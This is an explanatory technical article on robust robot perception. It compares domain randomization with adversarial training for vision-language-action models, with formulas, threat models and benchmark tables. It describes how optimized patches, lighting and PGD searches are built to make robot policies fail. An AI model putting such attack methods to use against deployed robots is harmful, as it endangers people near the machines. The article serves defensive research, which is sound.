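# Domain randomization and worst-case adversarial training for robust robot perception

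## Two training objectives and the threats they address

Many robots use a neural network to turn camera images into movements. Engineers train the network on a limited set of scenes, often simulated, and then put the robot in rooms with different lamps, tables and clutter. Someone may also change the scene on purpose to make the robot fail. Two families of training methods try to keep the network's output steady under such changes. Domain randomization trains the network on scenes with textures, lighting, camera positions and stray objects drawn at random from chosen ranges. Adversarial training searches within a stated limit for an image change that the current network handles badly, then trains the network on the changed image.

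Both ideas are older than deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos et al., 2021) cites as one precursor of domain randomization a 1995 experiment by Jakobi and co-workers, who added random noise to sensors and motors during learning and then moved the controller onto a real robot. The mathematics of adversarial training comes from robust optimization, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) traces to the statistician Abraham Wald.

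### From a camera image to a movement

Suppose a robot arm is told to put a red ball in a black bin, and a blue ball of the same size is also on the table. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) uses a task much like this one. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the arm, using a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh et al., 2025) divides a typical VLA into three parts. A visual encoder turns each small tile of the image into a vector (a list of numbers). A language encoder does the same for the words of the instruction. The backbone, a large vision-language network, takes in both sequences of vectors and produces an action.

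An action's components depend on the robot. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes them for OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA that many attack papers target. Each action has seven components: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one that opens or closes it. For each position and rotation component, the network picks one of 256 equal bins across the permitted range. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 on the action scale, so an error of one bin hardly changes the arm's movement. To have a visible effect, an image change must shift the output by many bins at once or by a little at each of many consecutive steps.

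After the arm has moved, the camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again. Write $s_t$ for the physical state at step $t$ (the pose of the arm, the positions of the balls), $R(s_t)$ for the image of that state and $\pi$ for the policy, meaning the whole mapping from image to action. Then

$$x_t = R(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \text{ follows from } s_t \text{ and } a_t .$$

An error in perception becomes a physical error at the last of these steps. Suppose a strange reflection shifts the encoder's vectors, and the policy moves the gripper too far left, knocking the red ball and making it roll. The reflection may be gone in the next image, but the ball has moved and the arm may be in a pose that the training demonstrations never covered, where the policy's errors tend to grow. The central point of *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is that removing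 a disturbance from the image does not return the robot to the state it would otherwise have reached. The policy studied in that paper, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts eight actions at a time at 20 actions per second, so each prediction covers 0.4 seconds of motion.

The link also helps the robot. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a change in what the policy observes affects the future only if it changes the action. For example, a poster on the far wall can alter thousands of pixels without affecting what happens next, as long as the robot still takes the same action.

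### The two objectives in one notation

Training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how far the network's output for image $x$ is from the desired output $y$. For a VLA that learns from demonstrations, $y$ is the action the demonstrator took. In reinforcement learning, which has no demonstrator, the negative expected reward replaces the loss, and the two training objectives keep the same form.

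Scene parameters, written $\xi$, are the simulator or augmentation settings that vary: texture, light colour, camera pose, distractor objects. A simulator $g$ turns one choice of settings into an image with its label, $g(\xi) = (x_\xi, y_\xi)$, a notation close to that of Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018), in *VADRA*. Domain randomization draws $\xi$ from a fixed distribution $p$ and minimizes the expected loss:

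$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\, L(\theta, x_\xi, y_\xi)\,\big].$$

Adversarial training starts from a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of images with labels and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations $\delta$. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it in 2017, it minimizes the expected value of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big].$$

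The search for the worst $\delta$ inside the brackets is the inner maximization. Its result depends on $\theta$, so the training program must repeat the search whenever the network changes. The objective takes the worst-case loss for each image separately, then averages these losses over the data set.

Suppose a policy has a loss of 0.1 under 999 of 1,000 equally likely lamp settings and a loss of 10 under the remaining one. Its average loss is about 0.11, which leaves domain randomization little to improve, but its maximum loss is 10. The average describes the robot's performance in use quite well if the bad setting turns up once in a thousand tasks, but the maximum is the better description if someone can choose the lamp setting.

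The maximum offers a stronger guarantee. Mądry and colleagues observe that if their objective has a small value, no allowed perturbation causes a large loss. This guarantee is reliable only if the search finds something close to the maximum, which is hard to verify for a large network. It also covers only perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$.

Making $\mathcal{S}$ as large as possible does not work, because no policy can find the red ball if an attacker is allowed to black out the whole image. Muratore and colleagues warn that an unrestricted adversary can always build scenes in which the robot cannot succeed and therefore learns nothing. According to Schott and colleagues, such training ends in a policy that gives every action the same probability in every state.

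The two objectives differ in whether they minimize the average or the maximum loss, and in whether they vary scene parameters, which affect the world before the camera records it, or the pixels of the finished image. These two choices are independent, so four combinations are possible.

| | Scene parameters vary | Pixels vary |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random draws | Domain randomization | Training with random noise or random patches |
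| Largest loss in an allowed set | Adversarial domain randomization | Adversarial training |

Khirodkar and colleagues fill the lower left cell, and they write the average and the maximum over the same rendering parameters. In their version an adversary picks a whole distribution $q$ of scenes:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim q}\big[\, L(\theta, x_\xi, y_\xi)\,\big].$$

The maximum is now outside the average. If $q$ is unrestricted, the adversary does best by putting all its weight on the hardest scene, so the expression reduces to a maximum over scenes.

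The two columns differ in whether the original label stays correct. When a pixel perturbation leaves the scene unchanged, the red ball is still in the same place and the old label is still right. When a change to a scene parameter moves the ball, the right action changes too, so the example needs a new label. A simulator can supply one because it sets the ball's position, but a collection of photographs can't.

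A paper's formula can include a maximum that the training program never computes. Watanabe and colleagues call their defence adversarial training and write its objective as an average over images of the largest loss over colour and sharpness settings. They judge the inner maximization too computationally demanding for a VLA, so they replace it with uniform random sampling over wide ranges. Unless the program keeps only the worst of several samples, this training minimizes an average loss and is much closer to domain randomization than the name "adversarial training" suggests.

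### Four kinds of change on one table

The scene with the two balls can change in four ways that call for different defences.

Natural variation is any change in the input that nobody designed to fool the network. For example, sunlight moves across the table, a colleague leaves a mug beside the bin, or a cleaner nudges the camera stand. These changes can be large but harmless, and a person can usually specify their ranges in advance. Domain randomization directly targets this kind of change.

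Optimized lighting or object placement uses the same scene parameters as domain randomization, but an optimizer has searched for values that make the robot fail. Watanabe and colleagues describe a spotlight with six numbers: the hue, saturation and brightness of its colour, and the lamp's intensity, height and beam width. Every image under that lamp is still an ordinary photograph of the table, and a random draw could in principle produce the same values.

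An optimized patch is a small printed or pasted image region whose pixels an algorithm chose to make a model fail. On the table it might be a printed card lying next to the red ball. Xu and colleagues write a patch attack as a replacement of pixels. With image $x$, patch content $\delta$ and a mask $p$ that is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else (here $p$ has nothing to do with a probability distribution), the altered image is

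$$x \oplus \delta = (1-p) \odot x + p \odot \delta ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The same expression equals $x + p \odot (\delta - x)$. A patch is therefore also a perturbation that one adds to the image: zero outside the mask, as strong as the pixel range permits inside it. The objective of Mądry and colleagues accommodates patches once $\mathcal{S}$ limits the area of the change and leaves its strength free. In the set-up of Wu and colleagues the patch measures 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, which gives an optimizer 7,500 colour values to choose.

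The mask can also vary. Earlier work mostly put the patch in a fixed or random place, whereas *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) searches for both a damaging position and damaging content for each image. A universal patch must instead work on every image with the same content, as a printed card must throughout a task. An attacker who can choose a new patch for each image can always do at least as much harm as one who must use the same patch for all of them, so a defence that truly withstands image-specific patches also withstands universal ones under the same limits on size and placement.

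A random patch has the same mask $p$ as an optimized patch but is filled with noise or an arbitrary picture. Experimenters need it as a control because any card placed on the table hides part of the scene and looks unfamiliar. Only comparing the two patches separates those effects from the effect of the optimization.

The classic case in research on image classifiers is a small change to every pixel. Each pixel's value may rise or fall by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, so the set of allowed changes is $\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\}$, known as an $\ell_\infty$ ball. A person would see no difference between the two images of the table. An attacker generally needs access to the image after it leaves the camera to make such a change, so Xu and colleagues consider it impractical against many physical systems and study patches instead.

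### What an attacker may change and know

Calling a model robust means little without saying what it is robust against. A threat model specifies this by listing what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows about the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also includes the attacker's goal, and argues that no experiment can seriously test a claim of robustness without a threat model. This reasoning applies well beyond security. As an example of differing goals, one attacker may want a robot arm to miss a ball in any way, while another wants the arm to move to a particular spot.

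An attacker with white-box access has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the loss. An attacker with black-box access can only try inputs and observe the outputs. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), most evaluations of defences assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence.

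Robot studies cover several points along this range. The patch attacks that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024 require all the VLA's parameters. The patch attack of Xu and colleagues requires the encoders' parameters but not the backbone's. The lamp attack of Watanabe and colleagues assumes no access to architecture, parameters, gradients or training data, but the attacker still has to run many trials, and the lamp's settings can't change once it is in place. Attackers can also be limited by time. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the attacker can use only the opening frames of a task.

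The threat model should also account for physical realism. Wu and colleagues paste their patch at a fixed place in the digital image and state that a printed patch under changing viewpoints is outside the scope of their study. A card on a real table changes in apparent size, angle and lighting as a wrist-mounted camera approaches it.

An attack optimized against the original network may fail against the defended one simply because the network has changed, even if it is no more robust. An adaptive attack removes that doubt. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) describes an attacker who discovers the defence and launches a new attack against the updated system. In practice, this means optimizing the patch or the lamp again against the defended model, which is a much harder test than reusing old patches.

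The survey *Physical AI* (2026) argues that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and should not be compared directly across threat models or goals.

### Measuring success and failure

Clean performance is accuracy or task success without any perturbation. Reports should give it alongside every robustness figure, because a policy that already fails half its tasks in good light has fewer successes for an attack to turn into failures.

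The usual measure for robots is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Attack papers often report an attack success rate instead, a name that can be misleading. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of patches on OpenVLA, lists an attack success rate even for the policy without any patch, because its figure counts failed tasks, including those that would have failed without the patch.

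Finer measures are based on the robot's movement. Wang and colleagues divide the deviation of each action component by its largest possible deviation and average the results, giving a score between 0 and 1. Watanabe and colleagues measure trajectory error, the distance in centimetres between the gripper's path with and without the attack, and count only attempts that succeed without the attack and fail under it. A policy that stops just short of the ball and one that swings the arm across the table both score zero on task success, but they differ in trajectory error, which matters for the safety of anyone standing nearby.

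Most of the VLA studies above run on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark originally built for lifelong learning research. Robustness work mainly uses four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with ten tasks each. LIBERO's default settings matter in any test of lighting because, as Watanabe and colleagues note, the standard configuration renders neither shadows nor reflections. They had to switch both on for their evaluation.

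## How domain randomization works and what it protects against

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on only crude simulated images to find an object on a real table from a single webcam image. Sadeghi and Levine had used a similar idea in 2016 to fly a real quadrotor with a network trained in varied simulated scenes, but they took their textures from about 200 prepared materials, most of them realistic. Tobin and colleagues used textures that a short program could generate in any number, and their task needed much more precision than the quadrotor's task of avoiding walls.

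### From a simulator to a real table

The procedure starts with a rough copy of the real scene. Tobin and colleagues simulated a table, a robot and eight simple shapes such as a cone and a cube, and placed a virtual camera by hand roughly where the real one stood. They then chose which scene parameters to vary and by how much.

| Scene parameter | What the 2017 experiment drew at random |
|---|---|
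| Textures of table, floor, background, robot and objects | One colour, a gradient between two colours, or a checker pattern of two colours |
| Distractor objects | 0 to 10 on the table, with varying shapes and positions |
| Camera position | Anywhere in a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm around the starting point |
| Camera angle | Up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) off in each direction |
| Field of view | Up to 5% wider or narrower |
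| Lights | Number, position, direction and the highlights they produce |
| Image noise | Type and amount |

For each training image, a program picks a random value for every parameter, and the simulator renders the scene and supplies the object's coordinates as the label. The network predicts the three coordinates from the image, and training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. The trained network then runs on real photographs without further training.

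These scenes don't look real and don't need to. If the cube is pink in one image and has a green checker pattern in the next, the network can't use colour to tell it from the cone beside it. Only shape and size stay the same across all the images, so the network has to use them to minimize its average loss. A real wooden table under office lighting then differs from the training tables only in properties that already varied at random.

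To test this, Tobin and colleagues took 480 webcam photographs in 2017, 60 for each shape. The object was alone in a third of them, among distractors in another third, and partly hidden by another object in the rest. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated training images, so about a centimetre of error still came from the difference between simulation and reality. This was accurate enough for a real robot, using two of the trained networks, to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

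The same paper also tested which kinds of variation mattered. When trained on 10,000 images, the 2017 networks did much worse if those images had fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting. With 1,000 combinations, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000. Varying appearance therefore mattered more than varying the arrangement of objects, at least with so little data. The test varied textures and lighting together, so it can't separate their effects.

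Without distractors in training, the network learned to tolerate new textures and lamps but not clutter. In the 2017 comparison, removing them raised the average error from 1.3 to 1.5 cm for an object standing alone, and from 1.8 to 7.2 cm with distractors on the real table. The training distractors did not have to match those in the test, however. Using a network trained in 2017 to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, the robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 attempts with other food items around it.

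Removing camera variation raised the error on single objects in the 2017 experiment from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. The real camera stayed still throughout, so this result applies to a fixed camera whose position the engineers had measured imprecisely. It doesn't show that the network would work with a moving camera.

The right ranges for these parameters are hard to guess. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) let an algorithm widen them during training. The algorithm generates increasingly difficult simulated environments for both the network that estimates the cube's state from camera images and the policy that moves the fingers. They reported that this greatly improved transfer to a real hand, which solved the cube using models trained only in simulation. An engineer must still decide which parameters can vary, and the distractor experiment shows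 how much can depend on that decision.

### Why training on unreal scenes can work

Khirodkar and colleagues offered an explanation in 2018, based on an existing theorem about learning from several sources of data. Suppose the training images come in equal numbers from $N$ sources, and the network treats them all alike. With high probability, the trained network $\hat h$ then satisfies

$$e_T(\hat h) \;\le\; e_T(h^*) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + C(m), \qquad s_i = 2\lambda_i + d(D_i, D_T).$$

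Here $e_T$ is the error on real images and $h^*$ is the best network of the same type. The term $C(m)$ shrinks as the number $m$ of training images grows. The distance $s_i$ between source $i$ and the real world has two parts. One is $d(D_i, D_T)$, which is large if networks of this type can easily tell the source's images from real ones. The other is $\lambda_i$, the smallest combined error a single network can reach on source $i$ and the real world. It is large if similar images have different labels in the two.

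With only one source $k$, the average distance in the formula becomes $s_k$. Khirodkar and colleagues treat every randomly drawn scene as its own source and argue that the average of many distances varies less than a single distance, which lowers the upper limit on the error. Averaging removes the risk of an unlucky choice, but it doesn't bring the simulator any closer to the real world. Suppose three simulated styles lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 from reality. Training on all three gives an average distance of 0.3. Training on one chosen at random gives 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6, which also average 0.3.

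The argument also gives no usable number. A flexible network can tell one particular image from almost any collection of others, so if each image counts as a separate source, $d$ is close to its maximum. Khirodkar and colleagues call the discussion qualitative. They do make an assumption about labels explicit, setting $\lambda_i \approx 0$ because a simulator has the labelling rules built in. This is reasonable for the position of a cube, but it also requires the simulator to contain the right things. Their example is that nobody can train a car detector on a simulator without cars.

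A guarantee for robots that act, and don't just label images, came from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They model the simulator as a set of environments that differ in hidden physical quantities such as friction. One environment in the set, $E^*$, is the real one, but the training program has no information about which. If $V_E(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, the loss from training in simulation is

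$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_{E^*}(\pi') - V_{E^*}(\pi).$$

The central step of their 2021 proof is short. Suppose there are $M$ environments, and some policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most $C$ in every one of them. Domain randomization, if it works perfectly, finds the policy with the highest average reward, so that policy's average shortfall is also at most $C$. The $M$ shortfalls then add up to at most $MC$. None of them can be negative, so even if the whole sum falls on the real environment,

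$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) \le M C .$$

When parameters vary continuously, the chance of drawing exactly the real environment is zero. Chen and colleagues then use the probability $q$ of drawing one within a distance $\eta$ of it, and the 2021 bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}) \le \frac{C}{q} + L\eta ,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the policy's reward changes between neighbouring environments. The factor $1/q$ measures how bad a result the average can hide. If one draw in a thousand resembles the real scene, the shortfall there could be a thousand times the average.

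The remaining step is to show that $C$ is small. If the set is finite and any two environments behave clearly differently in at least one situation, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that uses its early steps to identify its environment. For example, if a box slides further than expected, the friction must be low. The 2021 bound on the gap then grows very slowly, with the cube of the logarithm of the number of steps $H$. If some environments are nearly alike, a policy may never identify the real one, so they construct a different policy that keeps exploring while it acts. The bound then grows roughly with the square root of $H$. If the task is four times as long, the bound on the total loss about doubles, so the bound on the loss per step about halves. They also prove that no policy can beat the square-root rate for every possible set of environments.

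This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The real environment belongs to the simulated set.
- Random draws land near it often enough.
- The policy has a memory of what happened earlier in the task. Without memory, Chen and colleagues note, the loss per step need not shrink at all in the worst case.
- The robot can always get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. Without this, they show in the 2021 paper, the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the task.
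- Training finds the policy that is truly best on average.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for a robot arm with a camera. A ball that rolls off the table doesn't come back, and a policy that chooses each action from the current image alone has no memory. Chen and colleagues also let the policy observe the physical state directly, so their theorem covers unknown physical properties such as friction, but applies to unfamiliar visuals such as new wallpaper only by analogy. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues did see something like the predicted role of memory, when their policies with memory showed signs of adapting to the environment while they ran. Later theory, such as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), still relies on the assumption that matters most here, that the real environment belongs to the simulated family.

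### Ranges that are too narrow, too wide or badly drawn

If the ranges are so narrow that no draw resembles the real scene, $q$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The network may still work, as the Spam-can detector did, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

Widening the ranges can make draws near the real value much rarer. Suppose an engineer doubles the range of ten independent parameters, all of which already included the real value. Each draw now has half the chance of landing near the real value on each parameter, so $q$ falls by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. But "near" refers to the policy's performance. If the policy performs equally well on every texture, then all textures count as near the real one, and drawing strange ones does no harm. This is why the network did well in 2017 with textures that varied about as widely as textures can. Wide ranges become harmful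 when the task depends on the randomized property. For example, a policy trained to ignore colour can't find the red ball, and the same problem comes up again with coloured lamps.

How a program samples from a range also matters. Suppose a lamp's brightness runs from 10 to 1,000 units. Uniform draws fall below 100 only about 9% of the time, while draws that are uniform on a logarithmic scale do so half the time. Two engineers could therefore both truthfully report that they randomized brightness from 10 to 1,000, even though one trained a robot on far fewer dim rooms.

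Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a policy with a good average reward may do poorly in one region of the parameter space in exchange for higher reward elsewhere, so a careless parametrization can produce a policy that is brittle even within the training distribution. Their experiments test physics rather than vision, using simulated walking robots with varying mass and friction, but training on randomized images also optimizes an average and so creates the same incentive. For example, if dim rooms make up 9% of the training scenes and need a different strategy that reduces accuracy everywhere else, neglecting them may well give the lowest average loss.

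Vinitsky and colleagues discuss one remedy, EPOpt, a 2016 method that optimizes only over the small percentage of draws on which the policy does worst. Its objective lies between the average used in domain randomization and the maximum used in adversarial training. However, it can only help with conditions that appear among the draws.

### What current robot models tolerate

VLAs have seen far more images than the small network of 2017, so they might need less deliberate variation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, and then training one model further on more varied scenes. The table gives the percentage of the benchmark's 10,030 changed tasks that each model completed. $\pi_0$ is another publicly available VLA, and this version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained on all four LIBERO suites together.

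| What changed | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background texture | 34.8 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Blur, fog and similar noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
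| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| All tasks | 15.6 | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The first three models complete 76.5%, 94.2% and 97.6% of the standard, unchanged LIBERO tasks. Fei and colleagues removed changed tasks that all or most of their test models solved, so the figures overstate how often an ordinary change leads to failure. The comparison between kinds of change is more informative. Changing textures, which mattered so much in 2017, barely affects the stronger models. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose causes far more failures.

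Some of OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance to lighting changes comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose view changes less when the room lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three of the models with a wrist camera still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. When both images were black, success fell to almost zero. OpenVLA uses only the main camera, which helps explain its 8.1% success rate under changed lighting. A robot with a wrist camera can therefore score well on a lighting test even if it has learned little about lighting.

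Fei and colleagues created varied training data by replaying the actions from existing LIBERO demonstrations in scenes with new textures, lighting, camera angles, distractors and image noise. They kept only the runs that succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000 demonstrations. They did not move the target objects, because the replayed actions would miss them and they could not generate reliable demonstrations for those changes. They also did not vary the robot's starting pose.

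The gains largely match the variations covered in training. The success rate rose by 37.2 percentage points under a changed camera viewpoint, but by only 8.6 points with a changed starting pose, where it remained below a third. The camera angles in training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees, so the large gain shows that the model can interpolate between viewpoints, but not how well it would perform with a camera somewhere else entirely. The benchmark compares the retrained model with existing ones, but not with a model given the same amount of extra training on unvaried demonstrations, so some of the improvement may be due to the longer training alone.

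Real rooms tend to change in several ways at once. In a separate test on OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues combined changes in pairs, ran 2,000 trials per pair, and found lower success rates than the single changes would predict if their effects were independent. A policy that passes a lighting test and a camera test can therefore still do badly when someone moves the camera and switches off a lamp. The 2017 recipe drew new values for all its parameters for every image, so its training data included such combinations.

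Keeping some kinds of change out of training tests more directly whether robustness carries over. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 28 perturbations, 16 of them visual. The visual ones alter the finished image instead of scene parameters, for example by adding noise, hiding a region or rotating the picture. Training starts with mild perturbations, progresses to severe ones and ends with a shorter phase on clean data.

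Success rose on every family of visual perturbations used in training, for all three models tested. The gains ranged from 0.5 points for colour changes and noise on OpenVLA-OFT to 18.8 points for shifted, rotated and cropped images on $\pi_0$. The elaborate schedule seems to have contributed little. On OpenVLA, training on a simple mix of clean and perturbed data gave 51.13% success on these perturbations, compared with 51.25% for the full method. On visual perturbations held out from training, success changed by +0.06 points for OpenVLA, −0.63 for OpenVLA-OFT and +1.44 for $\pi_0$. On instructions with irrelevant text added, which were also held out from training, success rose by 15.3 to 43.5 points.

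Xie and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that robustness to unseen visual changes remains limited. The held-out perturbations were the same kinds of noise as in training, except that they varied from frame to frame, and none of the three original models had lost as much as two points under them. There was almost no lost performance to recover, so a change near zero is little evidence of how well visual robustness transfers.

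In the same paper, training OpenVLA on the right kind of noise was of almost no use once the noise became strong enough. After this training, OpenVLA completed 65% of its tasks under moderate Gaussian noise but only 1.0% under much stronger Gaussian noise. Under the stronger noise, the original model completed 0.8%, while a competing method called RobustVLA reached 60.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training. The effect also depended on the model, since their training raised $\pi_0$'s completion rate from 51.4% to 81.3% under the same strong noise.

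## How adversarial training works, from pixel changes to patches

Where domain randomization draws its training scenes at random, adversarial training runs an inner maximization for every batch of images.

### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues published the standard version of the loop in 2017. For each batch of labelled images, the training program does the following:

1. It adds a random perturbation from the allowed set to each image.
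2. It computes how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It keeps only the sign of this gradient and moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the program moves it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
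5. It updates the network's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels.

Steps 2 and 3 in one formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $x^k$ for the image after $k$ steps, are

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big).$$

This search is usually called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it increases the loss. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the 2017 experiments used $\varepsilon = 8$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the random start moves it to 103. If brightening it always raises the loss, the next values are 105 and 107. The third step would give 109, which is above the limit of 108, so the projection sets the pixel to 108.

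Step 5 relies on Danskin's theorem. If the search has found the worst perturbation and the loss is smooth enough, lowering the loss at that perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but in the 2017 experiments the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR10 photographs correctly in 2017, compared with 95.2% for the same type of network after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8%. Robustness also required larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the multi-step search, the networks gave the same answer for every image, even though they could learn the task from unaltered images.

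### Why a weak search gives false robustness

Because the search may miss the true maximum, training can reduce the measured loss either by making the network robust or by changing it so that this search no longer finds the harmful perturbations.

The second outcome occurred in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with one large step. A single step from the original image shifts pixels by the full $\varepsilon$, which produces a very restricted set of perturbed images, and the network overfitted to them. It seemed robust when tested with the one-step attack, but it had no robustness against the multi-step attack and did poorly on unaltered images too. One step can be enough when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the loss then rises almost linearly across the allowed range.

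In the same 2017 study, Mądry and colleagues tested how much their search might miss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better. They could not exclude a few isolated perturbations with a much higher loss, and their evidence concerns small changes to every pixel, so it may not apply to patches.

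### What changes when the perturbation is a patch

For a patch, the program takes the same signed steps but only inside the mask, and sets the limit $\varepsilon$ so high that almost any colour is possible.

Adversarial training with patches also has to find a location for each patch. The gradient shows how to recolour a pixel, but not what would happen if the whole patch moved to the other side of the image. The training program therefore needs a separate search over positions, or a rule for choosing them.

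An attacker makes a universal patch by finding one $\delta$ that maximizes the average loss over many images, whereas the loop above finds a new $\delta$ for each image. Training against image-specific patches also covers universal ones if the search works well, but meta adversarial training, a 2021 method, trains against universal patches directly.

Finally, the search has to allow for changing viewpoints and for errors in the printed colours. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over transformations. If $T$ is a distribution of changes $t$ to the picture, such as rotation, rescaling or a colour error, the search for a universal patch becomes

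$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, L(\theta,\, t(x \oplus \delta),\, y)\,\big].$$

At each step, the program estimates the inner average from randomly drawn transformations. In the 2017 work, the altered surface was meant to make a classifier choose one particular wrong class. It did so in 82 of 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle and 59 of 100 of a printed baseball, taken from many viewpoints. The classifier had recognized the same objects correctly without the altered surface. A wider range of transformations generally required a more visible change to the surface.

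The distribution $T$ plays much the same role as the distribution of scene parameters in domain randomization, and someone has to choose its ranges. But here the random draws help the attack, because they rule out patterns that work from only one angle. In 2017, Athalye and colleagues couldn't measure the true distribution of viewpoints, lighting and printing errors, but a rough approximation was enough.

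*Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used this kind of averaging during training. Its inner maximization searches for one perturbed image that raises the total loss over a set of crops. The perturbations are still small changes to the whole image, so the method covers changes in framing but not printed patches.

### Training against rectangles

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained classifiers against patches in general, without simulating any particular printed object. They assumed an attacker who places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern.

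Their program splits the inner maximization into two parts. It first slides a plain grey rectangle across the image to find the position that raises the loss most, then runs the signed gradient steps inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist a few positions and tests only those. Both versions may miss the worst case, because an optimized rectangle might raise the loss more at a different position.

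One test used stop signs with several small optimized stickers instead of the single rectangle used in training. The table gives the percentage of traffic signs that each network classified correctly in 2019. Randomized smoothing trains a network on images with random noise added, then classifies an image by taking the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of it.

| Training method | All sign types, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs with optimized stickers |
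|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7 | 100 | 25.0 |
| Adversarial training on small whole-image changes | 97.0 | 97.5 | 42.5 |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Rectangles, shortlisted positions | 95.8 | 100 | 84.0 |
| Rectangles, full position search | 92.5 | 100 | 90.5 |

Training on rectangles clearly helped, although the more thorough search lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by about six percentage points. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set contained only 40 stop signs and Wu and colleagues reported the best setting for each method. With the full position search, 7, 20, 30 and 50 gradient steps gave 85%, 79%, 90.5% and 88.5% in 2019, so the table shows the best of four results.

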